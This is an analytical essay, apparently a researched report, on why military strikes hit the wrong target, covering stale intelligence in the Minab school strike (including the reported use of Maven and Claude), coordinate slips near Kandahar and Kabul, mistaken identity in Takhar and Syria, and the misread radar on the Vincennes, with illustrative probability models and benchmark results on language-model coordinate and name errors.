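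Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. Commanders who knowingly bypassed warnings about old intelligence did not need a warning in Maven to know it was old. Perhaps the commanders saw the warnings in the original databases while staff working in Maven did not. If so, showing the warnings in Maven would have helped the staff but would not have stopped commanders who had already decided to go ahead.

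Accounts also disagree about the role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic that the military used within Maven. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role in the strike unclear, but also describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg (2026) that the company had no access to information on exactly how the military had used its models, and that the use in this case did not violate company policy.

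AI's most important effect may have been to speed up targeting. Even *27 Years Later*, which blames an old-fashioned database error, says that Maven and Claude may have made the rush to 1,000 targets possible. Target-list work that had taken hours took minutes. Judging by what officials told Bloomberg, commanders used the time they saved to attack more places sooner, when they could have used it to check the oldest records.

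### The UN finding and the unpublished report

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (A/HRC/63/61). The mission said US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective, and that this "went beyond mere negligence". It said they had acted recklessly, directing the strikes at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian.

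This finding concerns what the attackers knew about the risk of being wrong, and does not mean that anyone set out to kill schoolchildren. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal court would need to convict. CNN's report of bypassed warnings, if true, supports the charge of recklessness. The wording of those warnings would matter a great deal, because a commander learns much less from a notice that a file is old than from a note that the building may be a school.

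The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). The Pentagon declined to comment on the finding, and a senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. The mission also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

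Within a week of the strike, the US military had finished the first two stages of its usual damage assessment, which pointed to American responsibility. CNN reported that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official said the Pentagon's internal investigation was meant to replace that stage, because the agencies involved in the strike should not investigate themselves. One of CNN's sources said the two could have run at the same time.

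The official's concern about independence is reasonable, but it does not explain why Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned. Some of that information, including how a note was lost between two databases, could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran.

The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. On 19 May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July President Trump said old intelligence or a mistake might have led to the strike, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect the findings to be released before the midterm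 elections on 3 November.

By early December, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not released the report. On 27 November Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, again held the United States and Israel responsible, according to *‘We will never forget’* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. The public still does not know what the 2019 remark contained, who carried out the later reviews, whether the agencies vetted the target, or what Maven displayed to its users.

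### How quickly a database goes stale

A simple model shows why a large database will contain records like Minab's even if every entry was correct when an analyst made it. Suppose that each site has the same small chance of changing use in any year, written λ, regardless of its age or what happens to other sites. The chance that a site has not changed after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The expected share of wrong records is therefore

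1 − e^(−λt).

If 0.5 percent of sites change use each year and nobody has checked the records for seven years, λt is 0.035 and about 3.4 percent of the records are wrong, or 34 in 1,000. The rates here and in the table are illustrative. The table gives the expected number of wrong records per 1,000.

| Years since the last real check | 0.1% change a year | 0.5% change a year | 2% change a year |
|---|---|---|---|
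| 5 | 5 | 25 | 95 |
| 7 | 7 | 34 | 131 |
| 20 | 20 | 95 | 330 |

The bottom row is plausible because US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder.

None of these figures is an estimate of how many of the first 1,000 strikes on Iran hit the wrong kind of place. Many changes of use put no civilians at risk, such as when a barracks becomes an ammunition store or stands empty. The true rate of such changes is also unknown, although a command could estimate it by checking a few hundred randomly chosen old records against new imagery.

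Records also go out of date faster at some sites than at others. A missile silo rarely becomes anything else, but a building on the edge of a base can become a school or housing once someone walls it off from the base. Staff with time to check only some of their records should start with buildings like the one in Minab, even if other records are a little older.

In the formula, t is the time since someone last compared the record with the place itself. A review that relies on old pictures, or only confirms that the base next door is active, may put a new date on the file but does not reset t. The Minab record had been wrong for at least eight years when the strike took place, despite the reviews.

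Even a proper check removes only some of the errors. Suppose, again for illustration, that reviewers compare all 1,000 records with fresh imagery and spot 80 percent of the 34 wrong ones, or about 27. If a quarter of their corrections then stay in a tool with no link to the target database, only about 20 records change there. About 14 wrong records remain, including about seven that reviewers had already spotted.

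## Wrong coordinates: typing errors, formats and device defaults

In Belgrade and Minab, planners were wrong about what stood at the place they attacked. A strike can also go wrong when everyone has the right target in mind but someone gives the weapon the wrong coordinates. A more accurate weapon does not reduce this target location error, and it makes a hit on the wrong place almost certain.

Rasmussen (2007), in *The Wrong Target*, a thesis by a US Navy commander, compared the accuracy of American bombs across wars. The usual measure is the circular error probable, the radius around the aim point within which half the bombs land. It shrank from over 3,300 feet (about 1,000 metres) in the Second World War to about 100 feet (30 metres) in the 1991 Gulf War and less than ten feet (3 metres) in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001. If bombs scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-curve pattern,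 the chance that one lands within r metres of it is

1 − 2^(−(r/c)²),

where c is the circular error probable. Suppose, for illustration, that a slip has moved the aim point to a house 600 metres from the real target. The chance that a single bomb lands within 50 metres of the house is about 1 in 600 with the Second World War figure, 85 percent with the 1991 figure and practically 100 percent with the latest one. The old bombs were not safer for civilians, because air forces dropped them by the hundred. But a crew with one modern bomb now depends almost entirely on the numbers.

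Target coordinates often come from outside the aircraft, and Rasmussen thought this raised the risk of hitting the wrong target. In December 2006, an experienced F/A-18 pilot in Helmand, Afghanistan, had precise satellite coordinates from a controller on the ground and clearance to fire. He followed procedure and bombed a trench held by British Royal Marines, killing one of them.

### The battery change near Kandahar

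On 5 December 2001, US Special Forces and Afghan fighters led by Hamid Karzai held a hilltop at Shawali Kowt, north of Kandahar, the Taliban's last stronghold. Lieutenant Colonel David Fox, the battalion commander, recalled in Frontline's *friendly fire*, a set of interviews for American public television, that he saw a cave entrance 2.5 to 3 kilometres to the south. Navy F/A-18s attacked it with two laser-guided bombs, which steer towards a laser spot on the target, but both landed slightly short. Air Force controllers on the hill then arranged for a B-52 to drop a 2,000-pound JDAM, a bomb that steers by satellite to whatever coordinates the crew gives it.

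*'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002) gives an anonymous senior defence official's account of what happened next. The controller was using a Precision Lightweight GPS Receiver, which soldiers call a "plugger". Minutes earlier, he had calculated the Taliban position for an F/A-18 as coordinates in minutes and seconds. The B-52 crew needed decimal coordinates, so he did a second calculation and recorded the result. The battery then died and he replaced it. The receiver restarted showing its own position, as it normally did after a battery change. The controller didn't know this, mistook the numbers for the target's coordinates and radioed them to the bomber.

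The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* gives the same cause, also from unnamed officials, and adds that the airman failed to re-enter the target after changing the batteries. It is unclear where he had "recorded" the position. He may have had the right numbers beside him in a notebook and read the screen instead, or he may have stored them only in the receiver and had no other copy in the format the bomber needed. The format also played a part, because a B-52 crew that accepted minutes and seconds could have used the figures he had already worked out.

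The bomb killed three American soldiers, Jefferson Davis, Daniel Petithory and Brian Prosser, and injured 20. Flying glass cut Karzai's face on the day he became Afghanistan's interim leader. *Defense Department Report, December 5* listed five Afghan dead, and the Pentagon later raised its count to six. But Captain Jason Amerine, who led the Special Forces team, told Frontline he had lost about 27 Afghan fighters, and Karzai's brother put the number at 25. The higher figures are more credible because they come from people close to the unit, and a Central Command spokesman said he had no reason to challenge the brother's account.

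BBC News' *Pentagon admits friendly fire errors* (2002) reported that Central Command's inquiry was still open at the end of March 2002. General Tommy Franks, who ran the war, told Frontline only that he suspected either a bad location from the ground team or bad coordinates entered in the aircraft. The battery explanation therefore rests on anonymous officials, but it fits what happened on the hill. A mistyped digit could have sent the bomb almost anywhere, so it would very probably have missed the controller's own position.

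### The Kabul strikes of October 2001

US aircraft hit homes or aid stores in and around Kabul several times that October. The Pentagon gave different explanations for these strikes, and only the one on 13 October looks like a coordinate error.

| Date | What the bombs hit | The Pentagon's early explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October | Homes about a mile from the target at Kabul airport | Error in the targeting process |
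| 16 October | Red Cross warehouses | Taliban storage site; Red Cross use unknown |
| 20 October | Homes northwest of the city, half a mile from the target | Apparent guidance malfunction |
| 26 October | The same Red Cross warehouses | Human error in the targeting process |
| 26 October | Homes about 700 feet south of the warehouses | Apparent guidance malfunction |

On 13 October, a US bomb aimed at a military helicopter hit a residential area near Kabul. The Pentagon statement, printed in Voice of America's *US Bomb Misses Military Target, Hits Residential Area Near Kabul* (2001), cited reports of four dead and eight injured. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that one defence official blamed the miss on someone entering incorrect coordinates for the helicopter into a targeting system. He did not say whether the person had mistyped them or received them wrong. DVIDS, a US military news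 service, reported that a Pentagon spokeswoman blamed guidance systems for the bombs that went astray on 20 October.

The warehouse strike of 16 October was a misidentification. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S. Inadvertently Strikes ICRC Warehouses* (2001), American forces targeted the buildings because the Taliban stored military equipment there, and did not know that the Red Cross used any of them. The bombs destroyed relief supplies and injured a guard. In March 2002 the Pentagon added that the Red Cross had left the warehouses off a list of its facilities. The Red Cross pointed out that every roof carried a large red cross on a white background.

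Ten days later, two F/A-18s and two B-52s dropped eight more satellite-guided bombs on the complex. The Red Cross had again told US authorities where its buildings were, according to statements collected in the ICRC's *Afghanistan, Operation “Enduring Freedom”*. Nobody was hurt this time, but the buildings held most of the food and blankets meant for some 55,000 disabled and other vulnerable people.

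CNN (2001) noted that "human error" could mean a fault in the inputs or a mistake on the plane. A mistake on one plane is unlikely, because the fighters and the bombers attacked the same place about eight hours apart. Central Command's release describes the F/A-18 that hit the nearby homes as "intending to strike the warehouses". This suggests that the warehouses were deliberately included on the strike list and that nobody removed them after the first attack. If so, more careful typing would not have prevented the second bombing. Jelinek (2002) reported for the Associated Press that the second bombing was still under investigation the following March.

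### How small slips move a point

A degree of latitude has 60 minutes, and a minute has 60 seconds. One second of latitude is about 31 metres on the ground. The latitude 34°31.50′ is 34 degrees and 31 and a half minutes, or 34°31′30″. Someone who takes the digits after the point for seconds will read it as 34°31′50″, which is 20 seconds, or about 620 metres, too far north. The same misreading of a longitude moves the point about 510 metres at that latitude, because lines of longitude get closer together towards the poles.

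Reading the decimals in 34°31.75′ as seconds gives 75 seconds, which is impossible, so a computer can reject it. But 59 of the 100 possible two-digit endings, 01 to 59, give a wrong position that looks normal.

Military grid references use metres instead. An easting of 41230 means 41,230 metres east of the edge of a 100-kilometre square. If a clerk swaps the second and third digits and types 42130, the point moves 900 metres. Swapping the first two digits would move it 27 kilometres, probably far enough for somebody to notice, while swapping the last two would move it only 27 metres, which might still be in the right compound. Swaps in the middle are more dangerous because the point stays in the same town but lands on another street.

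Coordinates can also be wrong even when every digit is copied correctly. Each map uses a datum, a model of the Earth's shape and position that fixes where its grid lines run, and the same coordinates refer to different places on different datums. Japan replaced its old Tokyo datum in April 2002. The change shifted latitude and longitude in Tokyo by a little under 12 arcseconds each, a combined distance of about 450 metres. An analyst who copied a position from an older Japanese map into a system set to the World Geodetic System, the US military's standard, would make an error of that size unless the software converted it.

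Errors of a few hundred metres can kill the wrong people, as they did in Belgrade. In 2015, a US attack hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The intended target was about 400 metres away, according to CENTCOM.

### Why a wrong coordinate looks valid

Payment card numbers end in a check digit, a safeguard that coordinates lack. To calculate it from the other digits, a computer doubles every second digit, starting with the one next to the check digit and moving left, and subtracts nine from any result above nine. It then adds these results to the digits it didn't double and sets the check digit to bring the total to a multiple of ten.

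For the easting 41230, this rule doubles 0, 2 and 4 to get 0, 4 and 8. Adding the remaining 3 and 1 gives 16, so the check digit is 4 and the full number is 412304. If a clerk types 421304, the total including the check digit is 19 instead of 20, and the computer rejects it. The rule catches any single wrong digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits, except a swap of 0 and 9.

Ordinary grid references have no check digit. Every easting from 00000 to 99999 is valid, so a mistyped one still refers to a real place. Armed forces could catch many copying errors by adding check digits to messages that carry coordinates. This would not have prevented the Kandahar accident, because the receiver would have produced a correct check digit for the controller's own position.

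### Catching the error before the bomb falls

In a read-back, the aircrew repeats the coordinates over the radio so the controller can catch a misheard digit. At Shawali Kowt, however, a perfect read-back would only have confirmed the wrong coordinates the controller had sent. If the crew reads the numbers from the weapon's display after entering them, the controller can also catch a typing error in the cockpit.

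A minimum-distance check compares the target with the positions of friendly forces and warns the crew if the two are too close. At Shawali Kowt the distance was almost zero. The check would have worked even if the troops' position had come from the same receiver, because the crew would have seen identical coordinates for both. But troops sometimes need bombs close to their own position, so crews must be able to override the warning. The check also protects only people whose positions are in the system, so it would not have helped the families living near Kabul airport.

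Checking the coordinates against a written description of the target could have caught both errors. The coordinates sent to the B-52 were for a point on the hill, but Fox's cave was at least two and a half kilometres south of the hill. The wrong coordinates for the helicopter were for houses about a mile from the airport. The description has to be correct and specific, though, or reviewers may accept the wrong building, as they did in Belgrade.

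The plugger's default could also have been safer. After losing power, the receiver could restart with the target field blank, or label its own position as such until the user presses a key. Showing its own position makes sense in a navigation aid, since a lost soldier needs to know where he is, but it became dangerous when a controller used the same screen for targets. Loeb's official called the mistake understandable under stress and wanted better training. Training would help, but a controller under fire may forget a warning about batteries. If the field were blank, he would have no coordinates there to send by mistake.

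### Language models and coordinates

*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 language models on coordinate problems without giving them access to other software. The models scored an average of 88 percent when converting between decimal degrees and degrees, minutes and seconds. Most of GPT-4.1's errors were harmless differences in the number of decimal places, but in some it swapped the labels for north and east. A breakdown by region shows scores of 97 to 100 percent for the same task, so strict marking may explain part of the lower average.

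The models did much worse when they had to convert between latitude/longitude and metric map grids. They averaged 39 percent, ranging from 4 to 91 percent. For Ngong, a town in Kenya, GPT-4.1 gave an easting that was 25 kilometres off and a northing with a missing digit, which would put the town in Antarctica. A reviewer would notice the error in the northing, but might miss the 25-kilometre error if it were the only one.

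The models also could not reliably match coordinates to a place from memory. They named the right country in 59 to 97 percent of cases but the right city in only 1 to 23 percent. Without a map, a model might therefore detect that a target is in the wrong country but not that it is in the wrong city.

These scores understate what an AI agent can do now. The models date from January 2026 or earlier, and Truong and colleagues limited or switched off extended reasoning for most of those that had it. An agent can also use an ordinary conversion program that does the arithmetic exactly. The agent still has to specify the format of the numbers, and if it labels decimal minutes as seconds, the program will accurately convert the wrong position.

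Copying data is a separate risk with language models. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested models on reproducing long stretches of data inside computer code, and concluded that even the leading ones are unreliable when every character matters. Their training does not guarantee exact copying, and a model that has learned to be concise may shorten or rearrange a long, repetitive list. The test is closer to retyping a list of hundreds of targets than to copying one grid reference.

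Spoken coordinates add another chance of error. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026), a test of whether speech recognition recovers exact values such as identifiers and amounts, criticises the field's standard score because it can count a changed digit about the same as a missing "the". A system could therefore score well and still make an error that sends a bomb to the wrong street. Neither benchmark uses military target messages, so their error rates do not carry over directly to targeting. For written records, an agent can avoid copying errors by having ordinary software transfer the stored coordinate between systems, so the model never retypes it.

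## Wrong person: matching names, phones and records

A strike on the correct coordinates is still a mistake if the person there is not the intended target. Analysts identify people from names, phone numbers, photographs and reports, which different agencies often collect for different purposes. Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records, names or signals refer to the same person or thing.

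Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, show how hard it can be to match records, using testimony that a UN truth commission gathered after El Salvador's civil war. One record lists the death of Julian Andres Ramos Rojas on 5 August 1986. Another lists a "Jiliam Rmaos" who died in the same town on the same day. The records probably describe one man whose name a scanner misread, but they could describe a father and son.

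A clerk matching records can merge those of two people, such as a father and son, or fail to notice that two records belong to the same man. In a count of the dead, the first error makes the total too low and the second makes it too high. In targeting, a merged record can attach an insurgent's history to a civilian. Separate records for the same man can hide the facts that would have cleared him, because those facts are filed under another spelling of his name.

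### The Takhar strike

On 2 September 2010, US aircraft hit a car in a six-vehicle convoy in Takhar province, northern Afghanistan, and killed ten people. ISAF, the NATO-led force, announced the same day that the target was a senior member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, a militant group (ISAF Joint Command's *Coalition forces conduct precision strike against senior IMU member in Takhar province* (2010)). ISAF believed he was also the Taliban's deputy "shadow governor" of Takhar, and later named him as Muhammad Amin. But Afghan officials said the dead were election campaigners. The best known, Zabet Amanullah, was working for a parliamentary candidate.

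Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul, investigated for eight months. In *The Takhar attack* (Clark, 2011), she drew on interviews with survivors, police, senior Afghan officials and officers of the special forces unit behind the strike, and concluded that the unit had confused two men.

According to extracts from Clark's report in emptywheel's blog post *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence*, information from a detainee in US custody led analysts to a relative of his, Muhammad Amin. They monitored mobile phones to map the network around Amin, and one of the numbers he called was in Kabul. The analysts came to believe that someone had passed that number's SIM card to Amin, and that he was now using it and calling himself Zabet Amanullah.

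The analysts thus went from knowing that Amin had called a number to believing that he owned it. But a phone call normally connects two different people. Amin later said that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone about two days before the strike, when Amanullah explained which candidate he was supporting and why. If the analysts were monitoring the phone Amin used, they had evidence of a conversation between two men they believed were the same person.

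The unit also failed to connect the phone with the real Zabet Amanullah, because it treated his name as an alias, even though much about him was public. He had been a Taliban commander but laid down his arms in 2001 and later worked in human rights. According to The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'*, he lived openly in Kabul, studied English and computing, and had a stake in a pharmacy. Stamps in his passport put him in India for medical treatment while US intelligence believed its target was running operations in northern Afghanistan.

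The unit could have learned who he was from any local official or from election coverage on national television. When Clark asked about the real Amanullah, the officers said they were not tracking a name but "targeting the telephones", which explains how they found the car but not how they knew who was in it.

The mistake about one man's identity also led to the deaths of the other passengers. According to *The Takhar Case* (Clark 2014), the Americans assumed that everyone travelling with him in the convoy was one of his fighters.

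### The military's defence of the strike

Ten days after the attack, ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010) called the strike "selective, surgical and legitimate", though it could not rule out civilian deaths. It said that a second Taliban commander and armed passengers were in the car, and that video showed no campaign material on the outside. For the Frontline documentary *Kill/Capture*, Grey and Edge (2011) found scraps of election posters at the scene. Survivors also told them that police had escorted the convoy part of the way for fear of the Taliban.

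General David Petraeus, who commanded the international forces, told the filmmakers that "we knew" who the man was from days of continuous surveillance and other intelligence. Other US officials said Amanullah led a double life and his real name was Amin. A NATO spokesman said in NPR's *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* (2011) that the coalition had tracked him for nearly six months.

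But Michael Semple, a former UN official and an expert on the Taliban, found Amin alive in Pakistan in 2011 and interviewed him. The military could object that Semple had met an impostor or another man of the same name. According to a rebuttal quoted in *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011), Clark guarded against this by comparing the biography the special forces had given her with Amin's account and two other independent sources. An impostor would have needed to match the details in that biography.

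The evidence the military described in public does little to establish the man's identity, though its best evidence may still be secret. Continuous surveillance can show that the man with the phone is the man in the car, but not that he is Amin. The US crew that followed an aid worker's car around Kabul before a drone strike in 2021 was also wrong about whom it was watching. An official told Grey and Edge that insurgents said afterwards that the Americans had killed their target. But Amin said he learned from the media that the attack was meant for him, so the insurgents may have been repeating the same news rather than independently confirming his death.

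Takhar's governor told NPR that Amanullah had kept in contact with some Taliban fighters. Those contacts gave analysts a reason to investigate him and explain why his number appeared in Amin's network, but they do not mean he was Amin.

In the documentary, Clark said she did not know whether the unit had mixed up names or phone numbers. One commentator, quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, guessed that intelligence staff had shortened "Amanullah" to "Amin". The unit's account suggests the error came from the SIM card instead, and Clark agreed with that explanation in 2014. Many Afghans suspected a tip from a political rival, which the military denied receiving. By 2014 the military had not accepted that it killed the wrong man. In *Kill or Capture 3*, Clark (2011) thought Petraeus's public support for the intelligence might have made an admission harder.

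### The shepherd in Syria

On 3 May 2023, a US drone strike killed Lotfi Hassan Misto while he was grazing sheep near Qurqaniya, a village in northwest Syria. Syrian rescue workers identified him on Twitter as a civilian at 1:09 that afternoon. At 2:56, US Central Command announced a strike on a "senior Al Qaeda leader", according to a timeline from US Senator Warren's office. *Department of Defense Response to Civilian Harm Report from Syria* (Human Rights Watch, 2023), a joint letter from aid and rights groups, describes Misto as a former bricklayer and father of ten.

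This time the military admitted, in CENTCOM's *May 3, 2023 Investigation Findings* (2024), that US forces had misidentified the intended target and killed Misto instead. A brigadier general led the inquiry with ten people who had not been directly involved in the strike, and they interviewed more than 40 witnesses. They found that the strike had complied with the law of war and, according to CBS News' *U.S. military concludes airstrike in Syria last May killed a civilian*, did not recommend holding anyone accountable.

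Central Command kept many of the facts classified, including how the mistake happened. The mistake may have started with a name, a phone, an informant or the drone's video. So although the strike is confirmed to have killed the wrong person, mismatched records are only a possible cause.

Reports of Misto's death differ on his name and age, so a program that required both to match would treat him as several people. Human Rights Watch called him Lotfi Hassan Misto, aged 56, and CENTCOM called him Lutfi Hasan Masto. Airwars gave his age as 60 and in one place spelled his first name "Lufti".

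### How much a match proves

Since records of the same person often disagree, most serious matching software works with probabilities. In 1959, researchers in Canada linked about 34,000 birth records to 114,000 marriage records by computer. They found about 98.3 percent of the true matches, and 0.7 percent of their links were wrong. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned the approach into a general theory in 1969.

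The Fellegi–Sunter method uses two numbers for each field, such as a name or date of birth. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person. The second, u, is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to record-linkage software, describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Each agreeing field multiplies the odds of a match:

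odds after = odds before × (m₁/u₁) × (m₂/u₂) × …

Suppose analysts are looking for one man among 100,000 people (all numbers here are illustrative). They find someone with the target's name who has also phoned one of the target's known contacts. For the name, m is 0.95 and u is 0.01, so agreement multiplies the odds by 95. For the contact, m is 0.8 and u is 0.02, so agreement multiplies the odds by another 40. The odds started at 1 to 99,999 and are now about 3,800 to 100,000, so the chance that this is the right man is only about 4 percent.

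One percent of the 100,000 people have the right name by coincidence, and 2 percent of those have phoned the contact, which leaves about 20 innocent people who match on both. The target himself has a 76 percent chance of matching on both. Anyone who picks from the people who match will therefore nearly always pick an innocent person.

The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If analysts already know that the target is one of 500 men in a district, the same two matches give a probability of about 88 percent. But men from one district are more likely to share names and know the same people, so both values of u should be higher than in the general population, and an analyst who keeps the old values will be overconfident.

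Multiplying the ratios is also valid only if the fields agree or disagree independently of one another. Binette and Steorts note that this assumption often fails, but that the method can still work well when the fields distinguish people clearly. A particular danger in targeting is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose one report in the example comes from an intercepted call to the contact, and a second repeats it without attribution. An analyst who treats them as separate evidence multiplies by 40 again, and the apparent probability rises from 4 percent to 60 percent. The commanders in the Takhar case cited multiple sources, but if all of those sources followed the same SIM card, they shared the same error about who owned it.

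A field that disagrees lowers the odds of a match, multiplying them by (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is about one twentieth for the name in the example. If analysts look only for agreement, they miss these reductions and the odds can only rise. Amanullah's passport stamps and his call with Amin should have lowered the odds in the same way.

Fellegi and Sunter allowed for three decisions: link the records, don't link them, or mark them as a possible link for someone to review. Binette and Steorts write that in 1968, a year before Fellegi and Sunter published their theory, Benjamin Tepping had proposed choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss. Under that rule, if a commander considers killing the wrong person 99 times as bad as missing the target, the match must be at least 99 percent likely. Raising the probability from the 4 percent in the example to 99 percent would take further independent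 evidence that is about 2,600 times as likely if the man is the target as if he isn't.

There is no public evidence that the analysts in the Takhar or Misto cases used this method, but anyone who infers identity from matching details faces the same problem.

### Common names, variant spellings and shared phones

Coincidental matches are more likely for people with common names. Sharing the name Xander is stronger evidence that two records belong to the same person than sharing the name John, so software can set u separately for each name. An initial and a surname can cover many people. Binette and Steorts cite a study that found 15,980 publications by a "J. Lee" in a medical database, where more than two thirds of all authors shared a name with someone else. Muhammad is among the world's most common names, and a match on it is weak evidence in Afghanistan.

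Writing a name in another script creates more variants. Arabic writing usually omits short vowels, so one journalist may write Misto and another Masto. Software can allow for this by comparing approximate sounds. Soundex, an old American system, keeps the first letter of a name and turns the following consonants into numbers. It gives Misto and Masto the same code, M230, but also gives that code to Masoud. The looser rule avoids splitting one man's records but raises u, because it also matches other people's names. It still misses some variants, such as Osama and Usama, because they start with different letters.

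A phone number identifies a SIM card rather than a person. Relatives share phones, and people sell them or lend them to friends. A call to a number that many people use, such as a shop's or a campaign office's, also reveals little about the caller. These problems matter beyond Takhar. According to a summary by the Afghanistan Analysts Network, the news site First Look reported in February 2014 that the US National Security Agency mainly used electronic surveillance, rather than human sources, to locate targets for drone strikes.

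The table changes u in the example and leaves everything else the same. All the figures are illustrative.

| Situation | u for name | u for contact | Innocent people who match | Chance of the right man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.01 | 0.02 | 20 | 3.7% |
| Looser spelling rule | 0.02 | 0.02 | 40 | 1.9% |
| Very common name | 0.05 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.8% |
| Contact's phone is shared or busy | 0.01 | 0.08 | 80 | 0.9% |
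| Common name and shared phone | 0.05 | 0.08 | 400 | 0.2% |

### Language models and names in other scripts

A language model can recognise that Misto and Masto might be the same name without a fixed rule like Soundex, but it may do worse when one record is in another script. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) studied this problem with names in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The researchers tried five schemes that automatically convert names to Latin letters, so that the model could compare them in one script. The schemes reproduced the spelling people used for only 0.8 to 4.5 percent of names. On average, the automatic spelling differed from the human one by roughly a third of its characters.

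The researchers also substituted the human spellings, and the scores came within 0.004 of those for names originally in Latin letters. The automatic schemes' spellings therefore caused the problem, rather than conversion itself. The paper suggests keeping the original name and adding the converted one in brackets. This would also suit a target record, because a later reviewer could still check the original.

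Models can also change a spelling by "correcting" it. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?* (2025) tested models on writing Tunisian dialect in Arabic script. Google's Gemini did best, while two open-source models scored 0.26 and 0.24 on a measure of how much of the correct character sequence they kept. Two other models were reasonably accurate but tended to replace dialect words with standard Arabic or English forms. That may do little harm in a translation, but a model that did the same to names could make two people's names identical. The test used models from November 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

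Neither test gives an error rate for matching Arabic, Persian or Pashto names in intelligence records. The first used a different script, and the second used whole sentences rather than names.

Even a good score on a matching test could mislead a military user. Suppose a model accepts 99 percent of true matches and wrongly accepts 1 percent of false ones. It would be 99 percent accurate on a test with equal numbers of each, but if it searched 100,000 people for one target, it would also return about 1,000 wrong people. A useful test would therefore report false matches separately for each language, and include many pairs of different people who have similar names, come from the same province and phone each other.

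## Misread sensors and video: Iran Air 655 and the Kabul drone strike

On 3 July 1988, the radar of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* tracked Iran Air flight 655 accurately from take-off until two of the ship's missiles hit it. The ship's tapes show an airliner climbing steadily along a civil air route, but the crew told their captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, a US strike team watched an aid worker's car for about eight hours, mistook him for a terrorist, and killed him and nine members of his family. In both cases, people misread much of what their equipment showed them, and investigators did not blame a broken sensor for either accident.

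### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, for a short flight to Dubai. The *Vincennes* and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* were fighting Iranian gunboats near its route. The missiles hit the airliner about seven minutes after takeoff, eight nautical miles (15 km) from the cruiser, and all 290 people on board died.

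The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combined radar and weapons system. The tapes recorded the airliner's position and altitude second by second, and most of the buttons operators pressed. They did not cover the consoles of the captain, Will Rogers, and his two main advisers, so it is uncertain what those three looked at.

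The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas the week before, and intelligence reports warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday. The previous year, an Iraqi jet had mistakenly hit another US ship, the *Stark*. The radar operators could not tell the size of an aircraft from their screens, so they needed other clues to distinguish an Airbus from a fighter.

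### A code from the wrong aircraft

One clue to the aircraft's identity was its transponder, a device that answers a radio query with a code. Military aircraft can answer in Mode II, while civil aircraft and many military ones use Mode III. Flight 655 answered in Mode III with the code 6760 throughout the flight. But about three minutes after take-off, the operator identifying aircraft reported a Mode II code, 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

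Fogarty traced this to the way two parts of the equipment worked together. The operator selected the airliner's symbol as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but a separate indicator displayed transponder replies only from a set area, which the operator had to move by hand. He left it over Bandar Abbas. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered the ship's query, and the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far over the water. The operator would then have seen a fighter's code while he had the airliner selected.

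The indicator did not make clear where the reply came from, but Aegis itself linked each code to a particular aircraft and never recorded a Mode II reply from flight 655. Fogarty could not establish which aircraft had sent the code, but his explanation fits both the tapes and the operator's report. He recommended that the Navy find a way to make the search area follow the selected aircraft.

After the operator announced an F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, another crew member put that label on the large screen in front of the captain. The ship then radioed a report of an F-14 to its headquarters in Bahrain, which had no usable live data link and could not check the identification. Everyone who saw or heard the label was unaware of the doubtful reading behind it, much as reviewers in 1999 did not know that the Belgrade coordinates were based on a guess about house numbers.

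Several crew members thought the ship's signals-intelligence room had also reported an F-14. The man on duty there denied it, though Fogarty believed the room had probably given the first alert. If the denial is true, the apparent second source may have been a misheard report or a repeat of the first one.

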